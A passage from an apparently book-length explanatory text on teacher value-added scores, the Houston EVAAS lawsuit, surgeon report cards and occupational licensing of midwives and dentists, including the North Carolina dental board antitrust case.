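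Money and timing may help explain the difference from the American findings. Surgeons in the National Health Service are paid mostly by salary, so they would lose fewer paying patients after a poor score than an American surgeon would, though their reputation may suffer just as much. By 2013 British surgeons had also been used to collecting results for years, and in heart surgery the profession had helped to build the system. New York's surgeons learned their first scores after a newspaper had already won the right to print them.

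### What patients can see now

New York still runs its program. The University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative* describes the reports on hospitals and individual physicians as annual, but they come out years after the operations they cover. The state published its 2013–2015 results in February 2018, and Northwell Health advertised the 2017–2019 results in April 2023, more than three years after that period ended. Pooling three years of operations makes a surgeon's score more reliable but also older, and by the time patients read it, the surgeon may have improved, declined or moved.

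The rest of the state's information is less detailed. Horner (2026), in *New York Hospitals Improve in National Quality of Care Ranking*, complains that the state's comparisons of hospitals are hard to find and run only through 2024. Its website about individual doctors lists disciplinary action but doesn't compare doctors' performance. In California, HCAI's *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft* page, which the state updated in November 2026, rates hospitals on their 2024 results for bypass surgery. Horner recommends the ratings of the Leapfrog Group, which large employers set up more than 20 years ago because they lacked the data to compare hospitals when buying health care for their workers.

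## Teachers' value-added scores: how they are estimated, how much is noise and how they were challenged

A value-added score has to separate this year's teacher's effect on a pupil's spring test score from the effects of every earlier teacher, the pupil's family and luck on the day. By comparison, a surgeon's part in whether a bypass patient survives is fairly direct.

American school districts wanted value-added scores partly because their existing evaluations barely distinguished one teacher from another. *The Widget Effect*, a 2009 report by The New Teacher Project, a nonprofit that recruits and trains teachers, examined 12 districts. Where principals could rate teachers only "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory", they rated more than 99 percent satisfactory. Credentials also did little to identify better teachers. Most districts paid extra for a master's degree, although economists had repeatedly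 found that pupils whose teachers had one learned about as much as other pupils.

### From test results to a score

Economists have built many versions of the model, and most share three steps. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) fitted one to New York City records covering about 2.5 million children and 18 million tests in grades 3 to 8. They scaled the scores in each grade so that the average was 0 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was 1.

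They begin by predicting each pupil's score with a regression of the form

score = teacher's effect + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is something the district knows about the pupil, and each b is its weight, as in New York's model for surgeons. The most important x's are last year's scores in math and English. Chetty and colleagues also include age, gender, ethnicity, absences, suspensions, special education and command of English, along with the averages of these for the class and the school. The equation has a separate term for each teacher so that the weights come from comparing pupils who had the same teacher. Otherwise, if better teachers tended to get pupils with higher earlier scores, the weights on those scores would include some of the effect of the teaching.

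Next they subtract the score that the x's predict from each pupil's actual score and average the differences over the class. Suppose a pupil's history predicts a score of 0.30 and the pupil gets 0.45, a difference of 0.15. If the average difference for the whole class is 0.20, its pupils scored a fifth of a standard deviation higher than similar pupils elsewhere.

The last step is to shrink that average toward zero, which is the score of an average teacher. A class can do well because of good teaching or because of luck, and the more room there is for luck, the less of the 0.20 the teacher should get credit for. The fraction to keep is the score's reliability. If teachers' quality stays the same from year to year, the formula is

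reliability = V(teacher) / [V(teacher) + (V(class) + V(pupil) / n) / T]

V stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. V(teacher) is the variance in how good teachers really are. V(class) is the variance in luck that a whole class shares, such as a dog barking outside during the test. V(pupil) is the variance in luck that affects pupils individually. n is the number of pupils in the class, and T is the number of years of data.

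Suppose the standard deviation is 0.15 between teachers, 0.55 between pupils and 0.10 for class-level shocks, and a teacher has one class of 25. The variance between teachers is 0.0225. The noise variance is 0.01 from the class-level shock plus 0.3025 / 25, or 0.0121, from the pupils. The reliability is therefore 0.0225 / 0.0446, or about one half, so a teacher whose class beat its prediction by 0.20 gets a score of 0.10. Three years of data would raise the reliability to 0.75. Doubling the class to 50 pupils would raise it only to 0.58, because a larger class does not reduce the class-level shock.

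New York's reports on surgeons print confidence intervals instead of shrinking the rates toward the average. Shrinking would have moved the Upstate hospital's rate, which was based on a single death, most of the way to the state average. A shrunken score is more accurate on average, but it makes everyone with little data look typical, including a very bad teacher who has taught one small class.

### How much is noise

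The figures in the example are close to real ones. For elementary school math, Chetty and colleagues put the spread between teachers at about 0.16 and the spread between pupils at 0.47, with classes of about 27. They measured reliability directly by checking how closely a teacher's results in one year matched the results a year later. It was 0.43 for math and 0.31 for English in elementary schools, and 0.23 for English in middle schools. An earlier research survey they cite found reliabilities between 0.2 and 0.5 for elementary teachers.

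A reliability of one half leaves a lot of room for error about individual teachers. In the example, about 12 percent of exactly average teachers would land in the bottom fifth after one year, and one in ten of the teachers in the bottom fifth would really be better than average. At the reliability of 0.31 for elementary English, nearly one in five of the teachers in the bottom fifth would be better than average.

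Pooling more years of results makes a teacher's score more reliable, but by less than the formula suggests, because teachers change. Chetty and colleagues found that a class's math results predicted the same teacher's results seven years later with a reliability of only 0.25. They therefore give recent years more weight, but a pooled score still partly reflects old work, as surgeons' pooled scores do.

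How much the noise matters depends on who is harmed by the errors. A companion paper, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013), linked the New York pupils to federal tax records and followed about a million of them into adulthood. It estimates that having a teacher one standard deviation better for a single year raised the share attending college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37 percent, and raised earnings at 28 by 1.3 percent. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one would add about $250,000, in present value, to the lifetime income of each class. If the district had to identify the bottom 5 percent from three years of noisy scores, the gain would fall to $185,000, and about 3 percent of the elementary math teachers it picked out would really be better than the median. A school board can accept that error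 rate because pupils would still gain substantially overall, but their gain does not compensate the teachers who would be wrongly dismissed.

Teachers' unions often quote a figure from the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014), which reported that most studies attribute between 1 and 14 percent of the variation in test scores to teachers. Opponents of value-added scores took this to mean that teachers make little difference, which the statisticians expressly denied. In the worked example, teachers account for only about 2 percent of the variation (0.0225 out of 1) because pupils differ so much from one another, yet moving 25 pupils to a teacher one standard deviation better raises all their scores by 0.15. The statisticians concluded that most opportunities to improve schools lie in how the system works rather than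 in sorting teachers.

### The dispute over bias

Averaging a teacher's scores over many years removes noise but not bias, and schools don't assign pupils to teachers at random. Principals send disruptive children to teachers who cope with them, and well-connected parents lobby for the teachers they prefer. If a teacher gets the disruptive children every year, and the regression has no variable for disruptiveness, her score will be too low every year.

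In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), the economist Jesse Rothstein tested three common value-added models on data from North Carolina. A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what her pupils learned in fourth grade, so a sound model should show no such effect. All three showed large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains, evidently because schools were sorting pupils in ways that the models did not account for.

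This proves that sorting exists but doesn't measure how far wrong the scores are. Chetty and colleagues reproduced the pattern in New York and then tried to measure the error, using what is called forecast bias. Suppose one teacher's score is 0.10 higher than another's, but if the school assigned pupils at random, the first teacher's pupils would gain only 0.09 more. The forecast bias is then 10 percent.

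They used the tax records to see whether teachers with high scores simply had pupils from richer families. Once the model accounted for last year's test scores, parents' income, marriage, home ownership and retirement saving explained almost nothing more, and leaving them out produced a bias of about 0.2 percent. They also checked whether test scores changed as predicted when teachers moved. If a school has three fourth-grade classes and replaces one teacher with someone whose score is 0.3 higher, the grade's average should rise by 0.1, provided the teachers' scores are unbiased. Across thousands of such changes, test scores moved by 97 percent of the predicted amount, which implies a forecast bias of 2.6 percent that could easily be due to chance.

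The same test shows how much depends on what goes into the model:

| What the model accounts for | Forecast bias |
|---|---|
| Full set of pupil, class and school characteristics | 2.6% |
| Last year's scores in math and English only | 4.8% |
| Last year's score in the same subject only | 10.3% |
| Everything except earlier scores | 45.4% |
| Nothing but grade and year | 65.6% |

Value-added models adjust for differences between students mainly by using last year's test score, while surgeons' results are adjusted for 40 clinical characteristics of their patients. This gives teachers an advantage, since few heart patients have a result from the same operation a year earlier.

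*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Rothstein's 2017 comment on the New York work, challenged its evidence from teachers who moved. Rothstein repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got nearly the same result. But when staff changes raised the average value-added score of a school's teachers, the new pupils' test scores from the year before were also higher, by 0.144 for each point of predicted improvement, which the incoming teachers couldn't have caused. He traced most of this to the original analysis leaving out classrooms whose teachers had no score from other years. After correcting for it, he put the forecast bias at about 15 percent. He estimated that, even on favorable assumptions, bias would put around a quarter of teachers in the wrong category. The estimated effects on college and earnings also shrank by between a third and four-fifths once he allowed for more differences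 between pupils.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) rejected Rothstein's criticisms of their methods in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, a reply in the same issue of the journal. The exchange ended without agreement, but the two sides are closer on the main point than the dispute suggests. A forecast bias between 3 and 15 percent means that the scores mostly reflect something teachers do. Rothstein's objection matters most for teachers with unusual classes, such as those who always get the advanced pupils, and a principal can help or harm these teachers by changing the class list. The evidence for long-run effects on earnings is weaker, and any claim that relies on it should carry that warning.

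Both sides studied periods when the scores had little effect on teachers' pay or jobs. The American Statistical Association pointed out that the scores may stop predicting learning once they are used to decide pay and dismissal, since teachers may then spend more of the year preparing students for the test.

### Newspapers publish the scores

In August 2010 the Los Angeles Times published value-added ratings of about 6,000 elementary school teachers by name, much as Newsday had done with surgeons' scores. Unlike Newsday, it had the scores calculated itself, hiring the economist Richard Buddin to work from seven years of pupils' test results that it got from the school district under California's public records law. The president of the Los Angeles teachers' union called for a boycott of the newspaper, but Arne Duncan, the federal education secretary, supported publication.

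Derek Briggs and Ben Domingue, of the University of Colorado, reran the newspaper's calculation in 2011 with additional variables, such as a longer history of each pupil's scores. Fewer than half the teachers kept the same rating in reading, and about three-fifths kept it in math. Only a small minority switched between effective and ineffective. The ratings therefore contained some information, but a reader looking up a child's teacher could not tell whether the rating depended on the newspaper's choice of model.

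As with surgeons, teachers seem to have reacted more than the public when their scores were published. Scott Imberman and Michael Lovenheim found that the scores of local schools and teachers didn't affect house prices in Los Angeles, as they should have if parents were moving to get better ones. Nolan Pope found that pupils of low-rated teachers did better after publication, while the results of high-rated teachers changed little. That fits Jonathan Kolstad's evidence that surgeons respond to learning how they compare with colleagues.

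In 2008 New York City and its teachers' union agreed that teachers would get private reports on their value-added scores, that principals would not use them in evaluations, and that the city would resist publication. Reporters then requested the reports with names attached, the city changed its mind, and the union sued and lost. In February 2012 newspapers published ratings for about 18,000 teachers. The average margin of error covered 35 percentile ranks in math and 53 in English, so a teacher in the middle of the English list could easily have belonged near either end. Bill Gates, whose foundation was spending heavily on teacher evaluation, had argued against publishing. That June the state legislature let parents see later ratings for their own child's teacher but prevented newspapers from printing the list. In 2014 a California appeals court let the Los Angeles district withhold teachers'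 names from a later set of its own scores.

It is hard to infer the New York union's motive from its agreement, because a union that only wanted to protect weak teachers could also have signed it. Confidentiality ended after a newspaper requested the scores, as it had for the state's surgeons.

### Federal pressure and the unions

While the newspapers were publishing, the federal government was paying states to build such scores into teachers' evaluations. Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion competition that the Obama administration opened in 2009, excluded any state whose laws stopped officials from linking test scores to individual teachers. States could earn the most points for their plans for teachers and principals, including evaluations that took account of pupils' progress. From 2011 the administration extended the idea to nearly every state by offering waivers from the harshest penalties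 of the existing federal law, No Child Left Behind. To get a waiver, a state had to agree, among other things, to make pupils' growth a significant part of teachers' evaluations. Washington State's legislature refused to require the use of state test scores in evaluations, and the state lost its waiver in 2014.

Unions contested the details in contract negotiations. Chicago's teachers went on strike for seven school days in September 2012, partly over evaluation. Illinois law already required evaluations to take some account of pupils' growth, and the contract that ended the strike kept its weight at the legal minimum. At the national level, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), said in January 2010 that test scores could form part of a teacher's evaluation if the tests were sound. She withdrew that support four years later, after districts had begun using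 value-added scores to dismiss teachers.

Sawchuk (2014), in *Houston Union Sues District Over ‘Value Added’ Evaluations*, thought the unions' weak point was their alternative to value-added scores. Their main proposal was peer review, in which experienced teachers assess their colleagues, but it reached only a fraction of teachers in the places that had tried it, and only members of the profession can score it. The unions were also not always so wary of test scores. In 2004 the AFT published an analysis showing that pupils in charter schools, which are publicly funded, independently run and mostly not unionized, did worse on a national test than other public school pupils. The AFT could fairly argue that an average over thousands of pupils contains far less noise than an average over one teacher's class. But it compared pupils' scores at one moment rather than their growth, which is a cruder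 method than the value-added models it came to oppose.

The unions also had allies whose jobs were not at stake. The American Educational Research Association, the main body of education researchers, cautioned in 2015 against using value-added scores in high-stakes decisions about teachers. The American Statistical Association had stopped short of that, saying that its statement neither promoted nor condemned particular uses. Many opponents still cited the statement as a rejection of value-added scores altogether. The Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* disagreed with that reading, even though the AFT, a teachers' union, had endowed the institute.

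### The Houston lawsuit

Houston relied on value-added scores more heavily than almost any other district. Starting in the 2011–12 school year, the district evaluated teachers on their classroom teaching, professional conduct and pupils' performance, according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2017). For most of the following years, pupils' performance counted for half of the evaluation. Where it could, Houston measured that performance with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which belongs to the software company SAS. The method descends from one that William Sanders, a statistician at the University of Tennessee, developed for Tennessee's schools.

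EVAAS compares the growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average. SAS divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and Houston used the result to sort teachers into five categories. A score between −2 and −1 was rated "below" average, and a score under −2 "well below". If the standard errors were correct, a teacher exactly at the state average had about a 16 percent chance each year of scoring below −1 and a 2 percent chance of scoring below −2. Over four years, the chance of at least one "well below" rating would be about 9 percent. Rothstein, who examined the system as an expert for the teachers, thought SAS had overstated the scores' precision, which would make these chances higher.

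In 2012 Houston added a new ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, "insufficient student academic growth as reflected by value-added data". It also aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether they met that goal. The district never came close, but it removed between 20 and 25 percent of those teachers in each of three years. It insisted that it hadn't dismissed anyone on scores alone. The court found otherwise from the record, which included letters telling four teachers that the board had accepted their termination because of poor pupil progress or low value-added scores. Dozens more took severance packages. Ravitch (2017), a prominent opponent of the scores, gives a much larger figure of 221 dismissals in a single year in the post *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, but the court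 did not rely on that number.

The local union and a group of teachers sued in 2014. Their case depended on the fact that nobody outside SAS could check a score. SAS treated its formulas and computer code as trade secrets and refused to show them even to the Houston school district, which was paying an estimated $500,000 a year for the results. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor hired anyone else to check them. It also told teachers that it wouldn't recalculate a score after finding a mistake, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

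The lawsuit did let one outsider, Rothstein, examine the code. The National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS*, a post by Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, the teachers' other expert, describes how he did this on a laptop in the office of SAS's lawyers, under a strict protective order, and still couldn't reproduce the scores. He also reported that the scores swung widely from year to year, that teachers with few pupils nearly always came out average, and that teachers whose pupils started with very high marks rarely scored well, apparently because the tests left those pupils little room to improve. Teachers of children still learning English tended to score lower, though neither expert could tell whether those teachers were less effective or the model was unfair to them.

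In *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014), SAS said that its models largely followed the American Statistical Association's recommendations. That may be true, but the association also wanted users to test a model's assumptions and see how far the scores changed under a different model. Neither Houston nor its teachers could do that, because they weren't allowed to see the formula. Companies that sell AI systems now claim similar secrecy for parts of their testing.

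### What the court ruled and what the union said

In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith ruled on Houston's request to end the case without a trial, and threw out three of the teachers' four constitutional claims.

Judge Smith dismissed the claim that the scores were irrational. Under federal law, a government policy survives such a challenge if there is any debatable reason to think it serves a legitimate purpose, and Rothstein himself had agreed under questioning that EVAAS scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results. Even accepting the teachers' criticisms as true, the judge concluded that the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. He cited similar rulings. In Florida, an appeals court had upheld a system that judged some teachers by the results of subjects or pupils they didn't teach. In Tennessee, a judge had reasoned that scores with 68 percent confidence must be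 good enough, since a civil trial requires only 51 percent. Judge Smith also rejected the argument that the rules were too vague for teachers to follow, and a complaint that Houston made principals bring their classroom ratings into line with the scores.

The judge let the procedural claim stand. A public school teacher with a contract has a legal interest in the job, and the state can't take it away without giving the teacher a fair chance to contest the reasons. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, and the appeals court held that a general description of its methods was no substitute for the chance to have the samples retested. He thought Houston's teachers were in a worse position, because scientists agree on how to detect cocaine in urine but not on how to measure good teaching.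 When the district argued that the scoring method was SAS's property, he said the company could keep its secrets and the district should drop the policy.

The judge was concerned with whether SAS had calculated each score correctly by its own method. He treated whether a correct score measures good teaching as a separate question. He made no final finding against the district, because his refusal to end the case early meant only that it could go to trial.

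In a statement that day, AFT president Randi Weingarten called the ruling a victory for the "contention that VAM is a sham" (VAM is short for value-added model). She also said that the algorithm had "no rational meaning", although the court had ruled for the district on rationality. The union was right that the judge bluntly called the policy unfair. But a district that published its formula, let teachers check their data and corrected mistakes could have read the same opinion as permission to keep using value-added scores.

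Houston ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and settled the suit in October 2017 without a trial. Under the terms described in AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district would not use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher as long as the teacher had no way to test or challenge the score independently. It would also set up a panel that included teachers to advise on evaluation, and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The local union's president said the settlement ended the practice in Houston because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, counts the suit among more than a dozen that unions brought at about the same time.

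Teachers had little success in federal court when they argued only that the scores were noisy, but that argument worked in New York State, where judges can overturn an official decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher on Long Island with an excellent reputation, got 14 points out of 20 for her pupils' growth in one year and 1 out of 20 the next, although her pupils had done about as well. In 2016 a judge threw out the lower score, partly because nobody had explained the swing. Noise and secrecy gave opponents their best arguments in court, and a union that wanted no measurement at all could use them as easily as a teacher who wanted a fair score. The districts had made those arguments possible by tying dismissal to unstable scores that nobody could check.

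### Whether evaluation reform improved learning

The federal pressure had ended by the time of the Houston ruling. In December 2015 Congress passed the Every Student Succeeds Act, which forbids the education secretary to tell states how to evaluate teachers. The unions supported it, as did Republicans who disliked federal control.

The most thorough national assessment of teacher evaluation reforms is by Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues. Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, D.C. introduced major reforms in different years, so the researchers could compare pupils in states that had started with pupils in states that hadn't yet. On average, the reforms had no detectable effect on test scores, high school graduation or college enrollment. The estimates were precise enough to rule out test score gains of 0.015 standard deviations or more. States with more rigorous systems did no better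 than the rest, which makes it harder to attribute the average result to a few weak systems.

Washington, D.C., introduced a teacher evaluation system called IMPACT in 2009, under the schools chancellor Michelle Rhee. It rated teachers on several classroom observations a year and, for the minority whose pupils took the relevant tests, on value-added scores as well. Teachers rated "minimally effective" two years running lost their jobs, while those with two top ratings got a large permanent raise. Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers just below each cutoff with teachers just above it, who were nearly identical apart from the consequences. Among those just under the "effective" line, the threat of dismissal raised the share who left voluntarily by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved their ratings the next year by about a quarter of a standard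 deviation.

Those ratings came from IMPACT itself, so some of the improvement may have been teachers learning what the observers wanted. But a later study by Dee, Wyckoff, Melinda Adnot and Veronica Katz used pupils' test scores. When a low-rated teacher left, scores in that grade rose by about 0.21 standard deviations in math and 0.14 in reading, because the replacement was usually better.

Both findings can be true because Washington acted on its ratings and most places didn't. Matthew Kraft and Allison Gilmour looked at 24 states with new systems and found that in most of them fewer than 3 percent of teachers were rated below proficient, hardly different from when nearly all teachers were rated "satisfactory". Principals were reluctant to give low ratings to teachers they had to work with and would struggle to replace. Washington was also unusual in that federal law had taken evaluation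 out of union bargaining and private foundations helped pay for the raises.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the national hopes were too high in any case. If the spread between teachers is 0.15 and a state could identify its worst 5 percent perfectly, those teachers would be about 0.31 below average. Replacing them all with average teachers would raise the state's average score by 0.05 × 0.31, or about 0.015 in a year. The pupils in those classrooms would gain a lot, but the change would be almost invisible in the state's results. The gain might build up over several grades, but no state dismissed anything like 5 percent of its teachers. The study by Bleiberg and colleagues therefore provides little evidence about whether value-added scores can identify weak teachers, though it provides strong evidence that requiring states to calculate them didn't improve schools.

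Many states have since dropped the requirement. The National Council on Teacher Quality, an advocacy group that favors using pupils' results to evaluate teachers, counted 15 states that required it in 2009, 43 in 2015 and 30 in 2022. The 30 include states that let teachers set learning goals for their own pupils and then report whether the pupils met them, so teachers largely control the outcome measure used to judge them.

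In Houston the dispute is now about pay. The Texas legislature ordered raises for teachers in 2025, and the district, which the state had taken over two years earlier, planned to base them on performance. Texas AFT's *Houston Federation of Teachers Secures Court Victory in Pay-for-Performance Dispute* reports that a county judge partly blocked the plan. This time the union argued that state law promised teachers the full raise whatever their ratings.

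## Occupational licensing: how entry rules take the place of measured results

Surgeons and teachers are unusual because their results have been published. Most skilled workers face their main test before they start, when they apply for a license, a state's permission to do a kind of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that just over a fifth of American workers, from doctors to barbers, hold a license, and other surveys put the share at nearly a third.

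### What a licensing board checks

A state legislature creates a license by reserving certain tasks, called the occupation's scope of practice, for people who meet its conditions. Anyone else who performs them breaks the law, and states now have to decide how this rule applies to AI systems. The licensing law usually also sets up a board, which admits applicants, writes detailed rules and disciplines license holders.

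The U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) describes one such board. Six of its eight members had to be practicing dentists, and the state's dentists elected them. Dental hygienists elected the seventh, and the governor appointed a "consumer" as the eighth. The law gave public officials no way to remove an elected member. For a 2017 article, Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, reviewed the statutes governing about 1,800 American boards and found that 85 percent of the boards had to have a majority of members from the occupation they regulated.

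Applicants for a license usually need some schooling, a passing exam grade and evidence of good character, but the mix varies. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, collected the rules that American states set for midwives in the early twentieth century. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, with no exam. California, Washington and Wisconsin required a diploma from a recognized school of midwifery and a passing grade on a state exam. None of these states required evidence of how many mothers had survived in an applicant's care, though many applicants must already have been delivering babies for years.

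After a board licenses someone, it learns little about how well that person works. Renewal generally requires a fee and, in many occupations, some hours of further training. Otherwise boards depend on complaints and on reports of events such as criminal convictions and malpractice payments. In New York, the health department calculates death rates for heart surgeons' patients, but the education department issues the surgeons' licenses, and a high death rate doesn't by itself put a license at risk.

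Complaints are a poor substitute for measured results. If a surgeon's death rate is double the average, each family sees only one death after a dangerous operation and cannot tell that the surgeon's rate is high. Complaints are better at exposing conduct that a client can recognize, such as drunkenness, fraud or sexual abuse.

Boards have to judge newcomers by input standards, because newcomers have no results yet and waiting for some would mean experimenting on their first patients. That reasoning doesn't apply to a surgeon with thirty years of operations on file, yet such a surgeon generally keeps the license on much the same terms as a beginner.

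### What licensing is supposed to do, and what it may cost

The main argument for licensing is that clients can't judge quality. If patients can't tell a careful dentist from a careless one, both can charge the same, and the careless one has lower costs. A minimum standard removes some of the worst practitioners and lets people hire a stranger with some confidence. This matters most where harm is irreversible. A published death rate may help future patients, but it can't help those who have already died. In small practices, or for rare procedures, there may never be enough cases for a reliable score.

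The argument against licensing is that every requirement also keeps people out of the profession. With less competition, practitioners can charge more and may take less trouble. Higher prices lead some clients to go without, do the job themselves or use someone worse. These effects can outweigh a real improvement in quality. Suppose a stricter exam for dentists raises the share of fillings that last from 90 to 95 percent, but the higher price keeps one patient in ten away. Before the change, 90 of every 100 people who needed a filling got one that lasted. Afterward about 86 do, although every dentist is at least as good as before.

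A state can also certify practitioners without forbidding others to do the work. Only people who pass its test may use a title, and clients decide whether the title is worth paying for. This informs clients and restricts competition less than licensing does, but it doesn't protect clients who don't know what the title means or who, like a patient in an ambulance, have no time to check.

### Pay, prices and teeth

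The economist Morris Kleiner has done much of the research on what licensing costs. In a 2013 study based on a national survey, he and Alan Krueger found that licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without a license. The premium was much smaller for workers with only a state certificate. Later work that Kleiner co-wrote used more information about each worker and found a smaller licensing premium. Neither estimate shows whether licensed workers earn more because the license keeps competitors out or because they are better at the job.

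Dentistry can help separate these explanations because states set very different licensing requirements for it. *Do Tougher Licensing Provisions Limit Occupational Entry?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 1992) found that fewer dentists entered practice in states that failed more applicants. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) examined whether patients benefited from stricter licensing, using the dental health of young Air Force recruits and information about the states where they had lived.

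*Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, counts states as heavily regulated if they passed fewer than 80 percent of applicants and did not accept dentists licensed elsewhere. It counts states as lightly regulated if they passed more than 90 percent and accepted outside licenses. Military recruits from heavily regulated states had no better teeth than other recruits, but dental prices in those states were somewhat more than 10 percent higher.

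This study includes people who couldn't afford a dentist, because the Air Force examined recruits regardless of whether they had ever been able to pay for one, unlike the heart surgery studies that counted only people who had an operation. But recruits are young and mostly healthy, and a bad dentist may do damage that takes decades to appear. The study shows that making an existing license harder to get didn't help, but it can't show what would happen without one, because every state in the comparison licensed its dentists.

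The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) at Utah State University cites a Mercatus Center review of 19 studies. Both centers are market-oriented. Three of the studies found that licensing improved results for consumers, four found that it made them worse, and twelve were unclear, mixed or neutral. If licensing reliably improved quality, more of the studies should have found a benefit. But many such studies are weak tests, partly because a patient's health now depends on so many specialists that the effect of licensing one of them is hard to isolate.

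### The midwives

Anderson and colleagues avoided that problem by studying American childbirth between 1900 and 1940. Most women gave birth at home with a single attendant, either a doctor or a midwife. Before the licensing laws, nobody regulated midwives. Twenty-two states began licensing them in different years, so the researchers could use the difference-in-differences method that Dranove and colleagues had applied to heart patients.

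Licensing midwives reduced deaths from pregnancy and childbirth by 7 to 8 percent. The average rate over the period was about 650 deaths per 100,000 live births, so the reduction was roughly 50 deaths per 100,000. Midwives attended perhaps 40 percent of births before the First World War. If that share stayed the same and all the improvement came among their clients, those women's risk fell by about 18 percent.

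Three checks support this result. Death rates were not already falling unusually fast in the year before a law took effect. If doctors and midwives had just been learning to keep their hands clean, deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth should have fallen too, but the laws were not associated with deaths from either cause. The estimate also barely changed when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend.

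The midwife license saved lives, even though doctors had pushed for it on dubious grounds. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, an infection that caused around half of deaths in childbirth at the turn of the century, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found that mothers attended by a doctor died more often than those attended by a trained midwife. Doctors were more likely to have come from a patient with an infectious disease, and they overused forceps. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence to counter the campaign.

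Midwife licensing helped and tougher dental licensing didn't, most likely because the two occupations started from different levels of training. Some untrained midwives in 1900 didn't know basics such as when to call for help, and a license could require that knowledge. By the late twentieth century every American dentist had been through dental school, so failing a few more applicants did little except reduce the number of dentists. An occupation's first requirement can help a lot and later additions may do almost nothing, but the profession can use the early success to defend both.

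A license can also widen choice if the alternative is a ban. Kiser (2024) found that when modern states began to license midwives who aren't nurses, home births rose by 20 to 30 percent, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies.

### The dentists' board and the teeth whiteners

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 people who weren't dentists were doing it for less, some of them at mall kiosks. Dentists complained to the licensing board. A few warned of harm to customers, but most objected chiefly to the low prices. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during these years earned substantial fees from whitening teeth.

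The board put one of its dentists in charge of an investigation, and neither its hygienist nor its consumer member took part. The board's chief operations officer wrote of "going forth to do battle" with nondentists. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters on official letterhead telling teeth-whitening providers and the makers of their products to stop. In many of them it warned that practicing dentistry without a license is a crime. It also persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn its own members, and wrote to mall operators suggesting that they consider evicting the kiosks. Nondentists stopped offering teeth whitening in the state.

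The state's dental law didn't mention teeth whitening. The board could have proposed a formal rule, but that would have needed approval from a commission that the legislature appoints. The board could also have asked a court for an injunction, as any resident of the state could. By sending letters instead, it avoided both kinds of review.

In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, filed a complaint against the board. The FTC found that the board had unreasonably restrained trade, and rejected its safety defense because of "a wealth of evidence" suggesting that whitening by nondentists was safe. It ordered the board to stop sending the letters and to tell every recipient that they could ask a state court to rule on their rights.

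The board's main defense was that competition law didn't apply to it. If a group of dentists had agreed to drive out the whiteners with threats, they would probably have broken the Sherman Act, the main federal law against such agreements. But in *Parker v. Brown*, a 1943 case about a California program that limited sales of raisins, the Supreme Court had held that the act doesn't apply to the states. The board said it was a state agency and so had the same immunity.

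In February 2015 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against North Carolina's board. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion relied on a test from an earlier case about California wine merchants. Under that test, private parties who restrict competition under state authority are immune from antitrust law only if the state has clearly stated a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises what they do. The Court held that a board must meet the supervision requirement if "a controlling number" of its decision-makers are active in the occupation it regulates. North Carolina's board didn't claim that the state had supervised it.

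Kennedy wrote that ethical standards can blend with a wish to keep out competitors in ways that even the people involved find hard to see. He therefore looked at who sat on the board rather than at their motives, and did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. Supervision doesn't have to be constant, but the possibility that someone might step in isn't enough. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, have the power to veto or change it, and not be active in the same market.

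Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, thought that the board was plainly a state agency and that this settled the matter. He agreed that occupations often use licensing to help themselves, but the raisin growers had also served their own interests through a program that needed their votes to take effect, and the Court had upheld it. He also warned of practical problems. States put dentists on dental boards because dentists understand dentistry, and a board of accountants would be less self-interested but less competent. It was unclear whether a "controlling number" meant a majority, or whether an orthodontist who never whitened teeth would count as a competitor.

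The ruling had some effect. Oklahoma's governor told boards to send many of their decisions to the attorney general for review, and Georgia gave its governor power to veto boards' rules. In Texas, the telemedicine company Teladoc sued the medical board over a rule requiring doctors to examine a patient in person before prescribing. A federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, finding that the state supervised the board too little, and the company dropped it after the legislature changed the law in 2017.

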